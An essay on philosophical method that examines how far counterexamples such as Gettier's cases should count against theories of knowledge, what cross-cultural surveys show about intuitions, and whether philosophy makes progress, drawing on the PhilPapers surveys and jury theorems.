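Epistemologists usually abandon a theory once it clashes with a clear judgment about a case, but moral philosophers are slower to do so. Utilitarianism implies that it could be right to punish an innocent person if that did enough good. Most people find this wrong, but few philosophers think it immediately refutes utilitarianism. In *What Good are Counterexamples?*, Weatherson (2003) thinks that the moral philosophers' practice is usually better, and that it is possible, though perhaps not likely, that knowledge is justified true belief after all.

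Weatherson grants that Smith doesn't seem to know, but appearances have often misled people. In experiments, many people judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, which is impossible. For thousands of years, slavery seemed acceptable to many people. People can even be wrong about what their own words apply to. Those who once called whales fish used the word as others around them did, but they were still mistaken, because living in water turned out not to be the most important thing that most fish have in common.

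Weatherson's alternative is to judge a theory on four things together:

- how few judgments about cases it conflicts with, and how strong those judgments are
- whether it has unacceptable theoretical consequences
- whether it explains something theoretically important in terms that are themselves important
- how simple it is

The justified-true-belief theory does badly on judgments about cases, but it seems to Weatherson to do better than its rivals on everything else. If so, it could be the best theory overall.

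An obvious objection is that if everyone agreed to say that Smith knows, the word "know" would seem to have acquired a new meaning. Weatherson replies with an account of meaning taken from David Lewis. On this account, a word refers to whatever property best combines fitting the way people use the word with being *natural*, which roughly means marking a real rather than arbitrary division between things. Natural properties are scarce, so if none of them exactly fits how people use "know", the word may refer to one that conflicts with some of that usage. In that case, people who say that Smith doesn't know are making the same kind of mistake as people who said that whales are fish.

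Peter Klein suggested a way to turn this reasoning against the theory. Some justified true beliefs are justified, in some sense, because they are true, while others, like Smith's, just happen to be both justified and true. If these two kinds of belief are quite different, then justified true belief is not a natural property, and the main reason for overruling people's judgments about Smith disappears. Weatherson finds the argument compelling at first sight and calls it a good illustration of how philosophers should use counterexamples. It relies much less on the judgment that Smith doesn't know, because one can see that the theory groups different kinds of belief together without first deciding which to call knowledge.

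### Overfitting

Williamson agrees that philosophers give too much weight to verdicts on single cases. In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson, 2023), a draft chapter of a book on philosophical method, he calls their practice *error-fragile*, a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg. A method is error-fragile if one mistake can do catastrophic damage, for instance by leading a community to permanently reject a true theory.

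Even a few wrong verdicts could lead philosophers to reject a true theory. Suppose they test theories of knowledge against 60 standard cases, and the accepted verdict on each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. A true theory conflicts with every wrong verdict, so philosophers who reject a theory after a single conflict would reject the true one about 95% of the time. If they waited for seven conflicts, they would reject the true one only about 3% of the time, but they would take longer to reject false ones.

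Philosophers have often revised their theories until no conflicts are left, rather than tolerating a few. Williamson compares this to *overfitting*, the statistical error of fitting a theory so closely to the data that it reproduces their mistakes. Suppose that x and y are always equal, and that a scientist measures y when x is 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gets 1, 2, 4 and 4. The third measurement is wrong. A cubic curve can pass exactly through all four points, but when x is 5, it predicts that y is −1 instead of 5. The straight line that best fits the data misses every point slightly, but it predicts 5.5. It misses the third point by the most, which gives the scientist a reason to measure that one again.

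The curve does worse because it has more adjustable parts, or *degrees of freedom*, so it can fit any measurement, including a bad one. In a definition, the extra parts are clauses. Philosophers add an "and" to exclude a case that doesn't seem to be knowledge, or an "or" to include one that does. Williamson thinks that theories of knowledge grew steadily more complicated in this way and kept failing on new cases, much as astronomers who followed Ptolemy kept adding circles to their model so that the planets would still move around the earth. He also points out that children and adults apply the word "know" quickly and easily, which would be close to miraculous if the concept were structured like a complicated statute.

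The 50-round chains look like the same thing happening fast, since the definitions became about nine times as long without becoming noticeably more accurate.

Complexity is sometimes justified, as one of Williamson's own examples shows. Around 1960 Saul Kripke added possible worlds to the models that logicians used for "necessarily" and "possibly". This gave the models an extra degree of freedom and was a great success. One way to tell a good addition from overfitting is to test the new theory on cases that nobody used to construct it. Philosophers could, for instance, ask one group to write a definition and another to collect cases and verdicts without seeing it.

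Another possible reply is that some concepts really are messy. Wittgenstein thought that games have no set of features in common and are related only by overlapping similarities, like members of a family. Weatherson doubts that knowledge is like this, and borrows an argument from William Ramsey. If a concept depends on a cluster of features, it should be easy to find things that fall under it but don't meet a proposed definition, and harder to find things that meet the definition but don't fall under the concept. Wittgenstein's counterexamples to definitions of "game" fit this pattern, since they are all games that don't meet the definition. But in nearly all the counterexamples to definitions of knowledge since Gettier, someone meets the definition and still doesn't seem to know.

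The calculation with 60 cases depends on mistakes being independent, and Williamson has a reason to think that many are not. He believes that people rely on *heuristics*, quick rules of judgment that usually work well. One such rule is to assume that small changes leave things as they are. By this rule, taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, and people who apply it often enough have to say that a single grain is a heap. Everyone uses the same rule, so everyone is tempted to make the same mistake, and thinking about the case more carefully may only mean applying the rule more carefully. If one faulty heuristic lies behind many of the 60 verdicts, a true theory could easily conflict with seven of them. In *Heuristics*, another draft chapter of the book, Williamson (2023) compares the resulting cases to fool's gold.

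Williamson rejects Weatherson's defence of justified true belief. He says that a defender would have to identify the heuristic that misleads people about Smith, give independent evidence that people use it, show how it produces the verdict, and explain why "know" nevertheless refers to justified true belief. Williamson knows of no promising attempt to do any of this.

Williamson also thinks that the old definition was already an example of overfitting, because it joins conditions that have little to do with each other. In Gettier's second case, Smith justifiably but falsely believes that Jones owns a Ford. He can then justifiably believe "Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona", and the same goes for any other claim he puts after the "or". Whenever that other claim happens to be true, the definition counts the whole statement as something Smith knows, even if he knows nothing about the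 other claim. A single justified mistake would therefore give him an enormous stock of knowledge. Williamson has shown that this is typical in simplified formal models, where a person knows, according to the definition, exactly those things that can be formed by joining a truth and a justified belief with "or". He concludes that justified true belief is an artificial category, which agrees with Klein's suggestion.

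This makes the case against the definition depend much less on people's reactions to a story about coins. Williamson suspects that philosophers who overfitted did not miss the correct definition of knowledge, because there is no correct definition of the kind they were looking for. If so, they were right to give up the old definition but spent decades looking for a replacement that doesn't exist.

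### Whether people share the verdicts

If people from different backgrounds judged Gettier's cases differently, philosophers would need a reason to trust their own verdicts over other people's. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported such a difference in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001). They told students about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob believes she drives an American car. Bob doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Of 66 students with a Western background, 74% said that Bob only believes that Jill drives an American car, compared with 43% of 23 East Asian students and 39% of 23 South Asian students.

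These samples are very small. With 23 people, a result of 43% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 26% to 63%. Three independent teams later looked for such differences and did not find them. One team, Kim and Yuan (2015), used the same story about the car, and the entry *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists their attempt as a failure to reproduce the original result. However, at least one of these later studies had only 24 East Asian participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

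Stich, one of the original researchers, then helped to run larger studies. For *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues surveyed 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. They analysed only 245 people's answers, mainly because they left out those who thought that the characters' beliefs in the stories were unjustified. In one story, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home, and a hospital tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital with a heart attack. Paul therefore has a justified true belief that his wife is in hospital.

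The researchers asked a plain question, whether Paul knows, and a contrast question, whether he knows or only feels that he knows but doesn't actually know. Some people say "he knew" when they mean only that someone felt certain, and the contrast question makes it easier to separate the two. When answering the contrast question, between 65% and 95% of people in each country denied knowledge in the two Gettier stories, with no significant difference between countries. Far fewer did so for an ordinary case of knowledge, in which a man looks at a red table in good light, so the wording doesn't simply lead people to deny knowledge in every case.

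The plain question gave a different result in India, where only about a third of the Bengali speakers said that the characters in the Gettier stories lacked knowledge. The researchers suspect this is because the usual Bengali word for "know" doesn't always distinguish knowing from believing. If so, some apparent disagreements about knowledge may come from differences in what words mean.

A second study, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2017), used the story about Paul at 24 sites in 23 countries, and in 17 languages. It collected answers from 2,838 people and kept those of 2,230. On the contrast question, roughly 70% to 90% of people at every site but one denied that Paul knew. These sites included one among the Nasa people of Colombia, who live in a non-industrial society. The exception was a sample of only 21 Bedouins in Israel. Answers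 to the plain question were much more mixed. A clear majority denied knowledge at eight sites but attributed it at five, including France and Italy. The study included no ordinary case of knowledge for comparison, so it relies more heavily on the assumption that the contrast question measures the right thing.

Men and women gave much the same answers, contrary to some earlier reports, but personality seemed to matter. Conscientious people denied knowledge less often. The researchers estimate that if 80% of the least conscientious people deny that Paul knows, only about 60% of the most conscientious do. Machery and colleagues find it hard to explain why conscientiousness should be related to these judgments, and say that people ought to suspend judgment if nobody has a reason to prefer one group's answer. That seems too strong here, since most people in both groups would still give the same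 answer. The effect is more troubling for cases where people are almost evenly divided.

Cases like Henry and the barns appear to be less secure. One early experiment found no evidence that people treat a case involving a counterfeit object differently from an ordinary justified true belief. But a later replication with three stories and 4,724 people in 19 regions found that people were less willing to attribute knowledge in Gettier-type cases. So the general effect is better supported than the early reports of cultural difference, though its strength varies with the story and the wording of the question.

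Researchers in *experimental philosophy*, which uses experiments to study judgments like these, have also checked how well the field's results replicate. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues, 2018), 20 teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015, and about 70% of the results replicated. In a similar project in psychology, only about 35% did, according to Daily Nous' *Experimental Philosophy and the Replication Crisis*. Three of the studies that failed to replicate were about differences between demographic groups. In one of these, the original study found no difference but the repetition did, so the failures do not show that all groups judge alike. The project also failed to reproduce a 2004 study by Machery and others that several other teams have reproduced, including one that tested children.

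Williamson takes the recent evidence to show that the verdicts philosophers accept are mostly the ones people naturally reach, whatever their ethnicity or gender. This removes the worry that the verdicts merely reflect the habits of a small and unusual group. It doesn't address his worry about heuristics, since a rule of judgment that everyone shares would produce the same agreement whether or not the verdicts were true.

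### Expertise

Some philosophers think surveys of the public are irrelevant because only careful and informed judgments should count as evidence. They argue that nobody tests a way of reading X-rays by asking people in the street, and that philosophers have spent years learning to notice the details of a case and to distinguish being certain from knowing.

The 2017 study offers some support for the related idea that reflection makes a difference. Participants took a short test of three problems, each with a tempting wrong answer that people are more likely to avoid if they stop to think. Those who got all three right had about twice the odds of denying knowledge on the plain question, and 2.7 times the odds on the contrast question, as those who got none right. If 60% of the lowest scorers denied that Paul knew, odds 2.7 times as high would mean that about 80% of the highest scorers did.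 So people who tend to reflect are more likely to agree with philosophers about Paul. Machery and colleagues note that earlier studies, some of which used the same measures, had found no such effect.

In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked hundreds of people with graduate degrees in philosophy about moral dilemmas, and varied the order in which the dilemmas appeared. In one pair, a person can save five others from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards a single victim or by pushing someone into its path. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected other academics, and in the 2012 experiment it also influenced which general moral principles they later endorsed. In the 2015 experiment, the effect was no smaller among philosophers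 who reported expertise on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion. Making people wait and think before answering didn't reduce it either.

The order in which someone reads two moral dilemmas has no bearing on what is right, so if the expertise defence is correct, we would expect training to reduce the effect of order. The effect does not make every verdict unreliable, since many people gave the same answer whichever dilemma they saw first. Philosophers' judgements about knowledge may also be more stable than their judgements about moral dilemmas.

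Perhaps it doesn't because philosophers seldom learn whether they were right, whereas a radiologist can compare a reading with what the surgeon finds. Weatherson recounts a similar point that the philosopher Robert Cummins made about Galileo's telescope. People could check the telescope by pointing it at distant mountains on earth and then going to look at them up close, but nobody has a comparable way of checking judgments about cases. Ernest Sosa answered that nobody can check perception as a whole from outside either, and that it would be absurd to distrust all of perception for that reason. Weatherson thinks there is still a difference, because people can check sight against touch, while judgments about cases don't divide so neatly into kinds that could check one another. Williamson's formal models are perhaps the nearest thing to an independent check, since they test the old definition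 of knowledge without relying on the cases of Smith or Paul.

Philosophical training may help people invent a revealing case, or work out what a theory implies about it, more than it helps them judge whether the case is a genuine counterexample. The five raters in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment agreed only modestly about which new counterexamples were genuine, though all of them had some philosophical training, except possibly Mahowald, who works in linguistics. Gettier's cases are famous partly because nearly every philosopher who read them reacted the same way. Most new counterexamples have not been selected for such agreement, so philosophers have less reason to reject a theory because of one.

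## How much philosophers have come to agree

Nearly all philosophers accepted Gettier's verdict on Smith, but they have never agreed to that extent about the mind, free will or the basis of morality. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, tries to state precisely what is missing. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), he argues that philosophy has seen no large collective convergence to the truth on its big questions. *Convergence* is an increase over time in how far inquirers agree on an answer, and the other words narrow the claim:

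- *Big* questions are those that people in the field would have listed as the most important ones at the start of the period, such as whether there is a god.
- *Collective* convergence happens across the whole community, and not just within one school or in one person's mind.
- *Large* means at least as much as in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period.
- *To the truth* means that the answer people come to agree on is correct.

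The questions have to come from the start of the period. Disagreement is part of what makes a question big, so any list of today's big questions would consist mostly of disputed ones.

The argument's first premise is that philosophers have converged less on their big questions than scientists have on theirs. The second is that if so, philosophers have also converged less on the truth. The second premise could be false. Suppose agreement in science rose by 40 percentage points, all of it on false answers, while agreement in philosophy rose by 10 points on true ones. Philosophers would then have converged less than scientists overall but more on the truth. Chalmers thinks the premise is safe as long as scientists' agreement is at least as likely to be right as philosophers' agreement. Most past scientific theories have turned out to be wrong in detail, but scientists can still have been right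 about a broader question, such as whether matter is made of atoms. Most of the dispute is therefore about the first premise, which is empirical.

### Two surveys

In 2009 Chalmers and David Bourget invited about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, to answer 30 questions, and about 47% did. This was the first PhilPapers Survey, named after an online index of philosophy. Each question offered two to four views, and people could accept one, lean toward one or give some other answer. Only one view, that an external world exists and scepticism about it is mistaken, had more than 80% support. Six more views had over 60%, and no view reached 60% on the other 23 questions.

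Sixty percent support is weaker agreement than it sounds. Chalmers suggests a measure that compares the rate at which pairs of people disagree to the rate expected by chance. The score is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is complete. On a set of yes-or-no questions where people would disagree half the time by chance, a 60–40 split on each question scores only 0.04, because a random pair still disagrees 48% of the time. An 80–20 split scores 0.36, and a 95–5 split scores 0.81.

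The second PhilPapers Survey, in 2020, had 100 questions and covered a broader range of countries than the first. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it. Each answered the 40 main questions and at least ten of the other 60. They largely agreed on some of the new questions. For instance, 82% thought abortion in the first three months was permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 89% thought cats are conscious. On Newcomb's problem, 39% would take both boxes and 31% only the closed one. On Sleeping Beauty, 28% were thirders, 19% were halfers, and most of the rest took neither side.

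A single survey can measure agreement but not convergence. To measure change, Bourget and Chalmers compared answers from 2009 with those of the 648 people who replied in 2020 from 100 departments similar to those surveyed then. On the eight 2009 questions that Chalmers had named as clearly among philosophy's big questions, support for the leading view changed as follows.

| Leading view | 2009 | 2020 |
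|---|---|---|
| There is an external world, and scepticism about it is wrong | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| There is no god | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| The mind is physical | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| There are moral facts | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Naturalism, which ties philosophy closely to science | 49.8% | 43.2% |
| Knowledge comes mainly from experience | 35.0% | 33.0% |
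| Ethics rests on duties, not only on consequences | 25.9% | 22.5% |

Five of the views gained support and three lost it, but the average change was a fall of about 0.1 percentage points. With samples of this size, changes of up to about five points could easily be due to chance. Eleven years is also a short time in which to look for changes of opinion on questions this old.

Some of the falls are partly due to the survey's design. In 2020 people could more easily endorse a combination of views, so fewer of them chose just one. PhilPapers therefore also reports each view's *swing*, the change in its support relative to the average change for all views on the same question. If every view loses five points, all the swings are zero. By this measure, naturalism lost only 1.7 points. The largest swing was 7.5 points away from the view that the standards for counting as "knowing" something are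 the same in every conversation. *Contextualism*, the rival view that these standards vary, gained 5.1 points.

Individual philosophers seldom changed their minds, and most swings among people who answered both surveys were under two percentage points. Belief in *a priori* knowledge, which doesn't depend on experience, rose from 71% to 75% in the departments but fell from 74% to 72% among people who answered both surveys, so the rise probably came from new arrivals.

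The level of agreement also depends on which philosophers are asked. Among philosophers who took a side on God's existence in 2020, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of everyone else. People who already believe in God may be more likely to choose that specialism, so the difference doesn't show that studying the arguments leads people to believe.

### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

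Nobody surveyed philosophers in 1909 or 1809, so to judge agreement over longer periods Chalmers compares progress on two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems for the new century. By 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, which discusses, among other things, whether matter exists and why past experience is a guide to the future. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and they have come close on hardly any.

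In November 2026 Alpöge's proof also settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is part of Hilbert's eighth problem.

The lists are not perfectly matched, however, because Hilbert chose problems he hoped mathematicians would solve, while Russell introduced general readers to questions that had been open for centuries. Olson, in *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement*, also points out that scientists have not agreed on some of their biggest questions. Biologists agree about evolution but not about how life began. Physicists accept general relativity as the best theory of gravity, but it conflicts with quantum mechanics, and no proposed replacement has won general acceptance. If progress required agreed answers to the biggest questions, physicists would have made no progress on gravity, which is absurd.

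This is a good objection to using the biggest questions as the only test of progress. It is a weaker objection to Chalmers's comparison, which requires only that scientists have settled more of their big questions than philosophers have. Olson does not claim that philosophy has progressed as much as the hard sciences.

### Aristotle goes back to class

Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, goes much further than Chalmers and says that philosophy has not advanced at all. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university. In a physics class, Aristotle learns that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and that an astronaut has tested this on the Moon. He is so shocked that he faints. Then he goes to a metaphysics class, where he knows exactly what the professor is talking about and raises his hand to correct some errors.

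Aristotle would recognize the topic, but he would need to learn a lot of logic before he could follow the proof that Scott's axioms imply that every truth is necessary. He might be surprised that nobody in an ethics class shares his view that some people are slaves by nature. Dietrich agrees that people now know slavery is wrong, but he credits activists and politicians, and adds that philosophers still disagree about why it is wrong. Even if philosophers deserve no credit, their answer is better than Aristotle's. Their disagreement about the reason is more troubling, since explaining such things is supposed to be their job. But people often know that something is true before they know why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

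The story also depends on treating physics and philosophy as separate subjects, which Aristotle did not do. He thought comets were an atmospheric phenomenon, and this was as much a part of his philosophy as his views about essences. Astronomers have since settled what comets are. Many philosophers say this is typical, because questions tend to stop counting as philosophy once somebody finds a reliable way to answer them.

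Philosophy's lack of agreement is clearly due in part to questions moving to the sciences once they can be settled, but Chalmers gives two reasons to think this doesn't explain enough. First, the sciences that split off often left the biggest questions behind. Psychologists have learned a great deal about memory and perception, but how the mind is related to the body is still an open question. Second, the pattern would explain why anything still called "philosophy" is unsettled, but not why some questions moved and others didn't, or what makes free will, for example, harder to settle than the nature of comets.

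Daniel Stoljar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, is more optimistic about the questions that stayed. In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* (2017), he argues that the historical record shows progress once we are clear about what the problems were. In a piece for Oxford University Press (2018), he distinguishes the topics of philosophy, which last for centuries, from the questions people ask about them, which change, so philosophers may have answered an old question and moved on to a new one with the same name.

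One of Stoljar's examples, which Dellsén, Lawler and Norton discuss in *Thinking about Progress*, comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. It consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. There are facts about what words mean.
2. If there are such facts, how people behave settles all of them.
3. If there are such facts, how people behave does not settle all of them.

Stoljar thinks philosophers have agreed to reject the second claim. Rejecting it would answer Quine's question, though it wouldn't explain what does settle the facts about meaning.

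Another example is Descartes's mind–body problem. Descartes thought that matter was nothing but extension in space, and argued that the mind could not be matter of that kind. Hardly anyone accepts this account of matter today. Philosophers now ask whether the mind is physical in the sense of modern physics, which is a different question.

Slezak (2018) replies in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?* that Stoljar neglects the historical evidence, and that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as in the seventeenth century. The debate about *zombies* seems to support this. A zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without experiences. Some philosophers argue that zombies are possible because we can conceive of them, and that the mind is therefore not purely physical. Descartes similarly argued that mind and body are distinct because he could clearly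 conceive of one without the other. In 2020, 24% of philosophers thought zombies possible, 37% thought them conceivable but impossible, and 16% thought them inconceivable. Philosophers have replaced Descartes's theory of matter, which Stoljar can fairly count as progress. But they still disagree about whether what we can conceive is a guide to what is possible, and that question is probably closer to what people had hoped to settle.

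### Smaller questions

Philosophers agree more readily that a particular view is false, or that one claim follows from another. Chalmers once asked philosophers on the internet for arguments that nearly everyone in the field regards as establishing their conclusions. They suggested dozens, the great majority of them against some fairly specific view.

A good example is David Lewis's 1976 result that a natural rule about sentences with "if" leads to a contradiction. The rule is that the probability of "if A, then B" equals the probability of B given A, and Lewis's argument assumes that it still holds after someone learns more. Take a fair die and the sentence "if it lands even, it lands six". One of the three even numbers is six, so the sentence should have probability 1/3. If someone learns that the die landed six, the sentence has probability 1, and if they learn that it didn't, the sentence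 has probability 0. The chance of a six is 1/6, so before they learn anything the probability has to be 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0, which is 1/6 rather than 1/3.

This proof is almost as easy to check as arithmetic, and it rules out a view that many people would have accepted. It doesn't establish what "if" means. Some philosophers respond that sentences with "if" do not state facts and so have no probability of being true. Similarly, nearly everyone accepts the proofs of the impossibility theorems in population ethics, but they disagree about which assumption to give up.

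Optimists such as Bryan Frances argue that there is much more agreement of this kind than people notice, because philosophers write about what they dispute and not about what they agree on. That is plausible, but the survey results suggest that philosophers can also see agreement that isn't there. The standard example of a settled point is that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, yet 24% of those who answered that question in 2020 accepted or leaned toward the view that it is. Olson lists contextualism among the views that few, if any, epistemologists still defend, but 55% of philosophers favoured it in 2020. These figures cover philosophers in every field, and epistemologists may well differ, but the figures are still a reason to distrust unchecked claims of consensus.

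### Four accounts of progress

Whether a change in philosophers' views is progress depends on what progress is. Dellsén and colleagues adapt four accounts of progress from the philosophy of science. Support for compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism, rose from 59% to 63%. Supposing that the rise wasn't just chance, it counts as progress on some of these accounts but not on others.

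On one account, philosophers make progress when the theories they accept get closer to the whole truth. "The Earth is a sphere" is slightly false, but it is closer to the whole truth than "the Earth is not flat", which is true but uninformative. The shift toward compatibilism was progress if that view is closer to the truth than its rivals, and a step backwards otherwise. Agreement has no value in itself on this account. Suppose everyone accepts a theory that scores 0.5 for closeness to the truth, and then a fifth of them switch to one that scores 0.8. The average rises to 0.56, which counts as progress even though they now disagree.

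Disagreement is more of a problem if progress means gaining *knowledge*, because knowledge requires justification. Many epistemologists think that a belief loses its justification when enough equally competent and well-informed people reject it. If they are right, nobody knows that compatibilism is true, even if it is, and the shift was not progress. Others think that a belief formed by a reliable method remains justified, whoever disagrees. Herman Cappelen compares philosophers to people searching a haystack for a gold coin. As soon as one of them finds it, they can say they have found it together. Dellsén and colleagues doubt that one person's success is enough, since others may be losing knowledge at the same time. The comparison also leaves out the difficulty that several philosophers may each claim to have found the answer and disagree about what it is.

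A third account measures progress by the number and importance of the problems that remain unsolved, as judged by the standards of a particular tradition. Compatibilists may think they have solved the problem of free will while their opponents think it is as open as ever, and on this account both can be right by their own standards. A tradition can also make progress by deciding that a problem doesn't matter, so the logical positivists would have made a great deal of progress when they dismissed most of metaphysics as meaningless.

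The remaining account equates progress with *understanding*, which means being able to explain or predict more things correctly. Philosophers could make this kind of progress on free will without anyone changing sides, for instance by better explaining why people under hypnosis or threat seem less free. On this account, disagreement about compatibilism would not be a sign of failure.

The lack of convergence therefore counts most directly against progress understood as knowledge. Dellsén and colleagues complain that Chalmers never says clearly whether progress means knowledge or closeness to the truth. Chalmers accepts that there are several kinds of progress, including better arguments and a better understanding of the issues. On an optimistic assumption about which views are true, he guesses that 10–20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 had true beliefs about the big questions of 1809.

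A few clear successes such as Lewis's cannot show that philosophy as a whole has advanced, because philosophers may have moved away from the truth on other questions. This has probably happened at least once. In 1951 Quine attacked the distinction between sentences true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences true because of how the world is. The distinction was unpopular for decades afterwards, but by 2009, 65% of philosophers accepted it. If there is a fact of the matter about whether the distinction is real, philosophers moved away from the truth either when they gave it up or when they accepted it again.

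### Denying a premise

Chalmers thinks the immediate reason for the lack of convergence is that opponents can nearly always reject a premise of an argument without giving up much. Mathematicians start from axioms, and scientists from observations, that hardly anyone in the field will deny, and they can reach surprising conclusions from them. Philosophers can start from the same axioms and observations, but to reach a philosophical conclusion they need a further premise, and that is usually the one their opponents reject.

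*Presentism* is the view that only the present exists. According to the theory of relativity, two people moving relative to each other can disagree about which distant events are happening now without either being wrong. This seems to leave presentists without a single, shared present. But the argument depends on the assumption that if one version of the present were special, physics would reveal it. A presentist can reject this assumption and still accept everything that physicists have measured. Chalmers counts this as one of the few cases where science has put real pressure on a philosophical view, yet 18% of philosophers still favoured presentism in 2020.

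Scientists can also save a theory by changing a background assumption, but after a while their colleagues stop taking the revised theory seriously. In philosophy the revised theory is often respectable. A simple form of utilitarianism implies that a surgeon should kill one healthy person to save five patients who need organs. Many utilitarians now say that people should follow ordinary moral rules in daily life, because doing so has the best results in the long run. The objection has led utilitarians to replace a crude version of their theory with a better one. Chalmers says that philosophical arguments typically lead in this way to "sophisticated disagreement". Adding more arguments doesn't help much, since someone who can reject each of them without giving up much can usually reject them all.

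This still doesn't explain why the premises are so easy to deny. Chalmers considers several deeper explanations besides the departure of solved questions, and thinks that each may be partly right:

- There may be no truth to converge on, at least in parts of ethics. But philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral truths, and that question presumably has an answer.
- The two sides may be using words differently. This seems common in debates about free will, but a real disagreement often remains after people have clarified their terms.
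- Philosophical claims may be too far from any data. But so is much of mathematics, where people agree.
- Philosophers may gain more than scientists do from disagreeing, or defend views because their teachers held them. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that this explains the whole difference between the mind–body problem and the human genome project.
- Human minds may be badly suited to philosophy, perhaps because our ancestors didn't need it to survive. But they didn't need abstract mathematics either.

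Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen hold the strongest version of the last explanation, that people are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions. Van Inwagen argues that we have made so little progress that we are clearly not far above the necessary level of intelligence, and that it would be a coincidence if we were just barely at it, so we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that people do seem to be just barely intelligent enough for a huge range of questions in science and mathematics, so it would not be very surprising if the same were true of philosophy. He suggests that even if McGinn and van Inwagen are right, people might still get the answers by enhancing their own minds or building machines more intelligent than themselves. More intelligence would help much less if the questions have no answers.

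## When agreement is evidence of truth

Philosophers who regret the lack of agreement in their field usually assume that agreement would be a sign of truth. The best-known argument for this assumption is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and it has two conditions:

- *Competence.* On average, a member's chance of choosing the right answer is above 50%.
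- *Independence.* Once we fix which answer is right, knowing how some members voted doesn't help us predict how the others voted.

If a group meets both conditions, the chance that its majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. When 101 judges are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 judges the figure is above 99.9%. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and adding judges lowers that chance.

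When judges vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 55/45. A vote for the other answer cancels it, so only the margin matters. If 1,000 such judges split 520 to 480, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are about 3,000 to 1 that the majority is right. Hardly anyone would become that confident about free will because 52% of philosophers were on one side, so people evidently doubt that philosophers both judge independently and are right more often than not.

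### Shared evidence

*Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith 2024) describes an extreme case of dependence, in which 99 people in a group of 100 believe something only because the hundredth does. The group's unanimous opinion is no more likely to be right than that one person's. Philosophers rarely copy each other like this, but people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence.

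Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors in a courtroom, and often experts on a panel, see the same evidence. If a criminal has convincingly framed an innocent person, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. If the evidence points the right way in 80% of trials and jurors usually read it correctly, even a jury of a million will be right in only about 80% of trials.

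*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) concludes that the independence and competence conditions are in fundamental tension. Looking only at trials with the same evidence might restore independence, since jurors may well misread that evidence independently of each other. But if the evidence is misleading, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the competence condition.

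Statisticians express the effect of shared errors as an *effective number* of judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together, the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of just 0.1, 101 judges are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise the effective number above ten. If each judge is right 55% of the time, a majority of nine independent judges is right 62% of the time, compared with 84% for 101 independent judges.

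Shared teachers, as well as shared evidence, can lead philosophers to agree. Quine, who taught at Harvard, attacked the distinction between truths of meaning and other truths. Smith cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most of his contemporaries at Oxford accepted the distinction, while most of those educated at Harvard did not. Agreement among a hundred philosophers from one department may therefore be no stronger evidence than agreement among a few who formed their views independently.

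### Smith's argument

Smith still thinks that philosophers may be independent enough, because they weigh each other's arguments for themselves. Smith's objection is about competence:

1. On many philosophical questions, we lack good reason to think that philosophers' average chance of being right is above 50%.
2. If we lack good reason to think this about a group, its agreement on an answer is no evidence for that answer.
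3. So on many philosophical questions, agreement among philosophers is no evidence of truth.

The main support for the first premise is *myside bias*, the tendency to look for, produce and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues showed people two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that favoured their own view more convincing. Other researchers have found that people think of more arguments for their own side. More intelligent people seem to be just as biased, and in several studies the correlation between bias and intelligence was zero.

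Most of these experiments used university students, so they don't show how biased philosophers are about philosophy. Doubting evidence because it conflicts with one's beliefs can also be reasonable, as when a chemist doubts a report that someone has turned lead into gold with vinegar. But philosophers probably have this bias too, since their training did not stop the order in which they read moral dilemmas from affecting their judgments.

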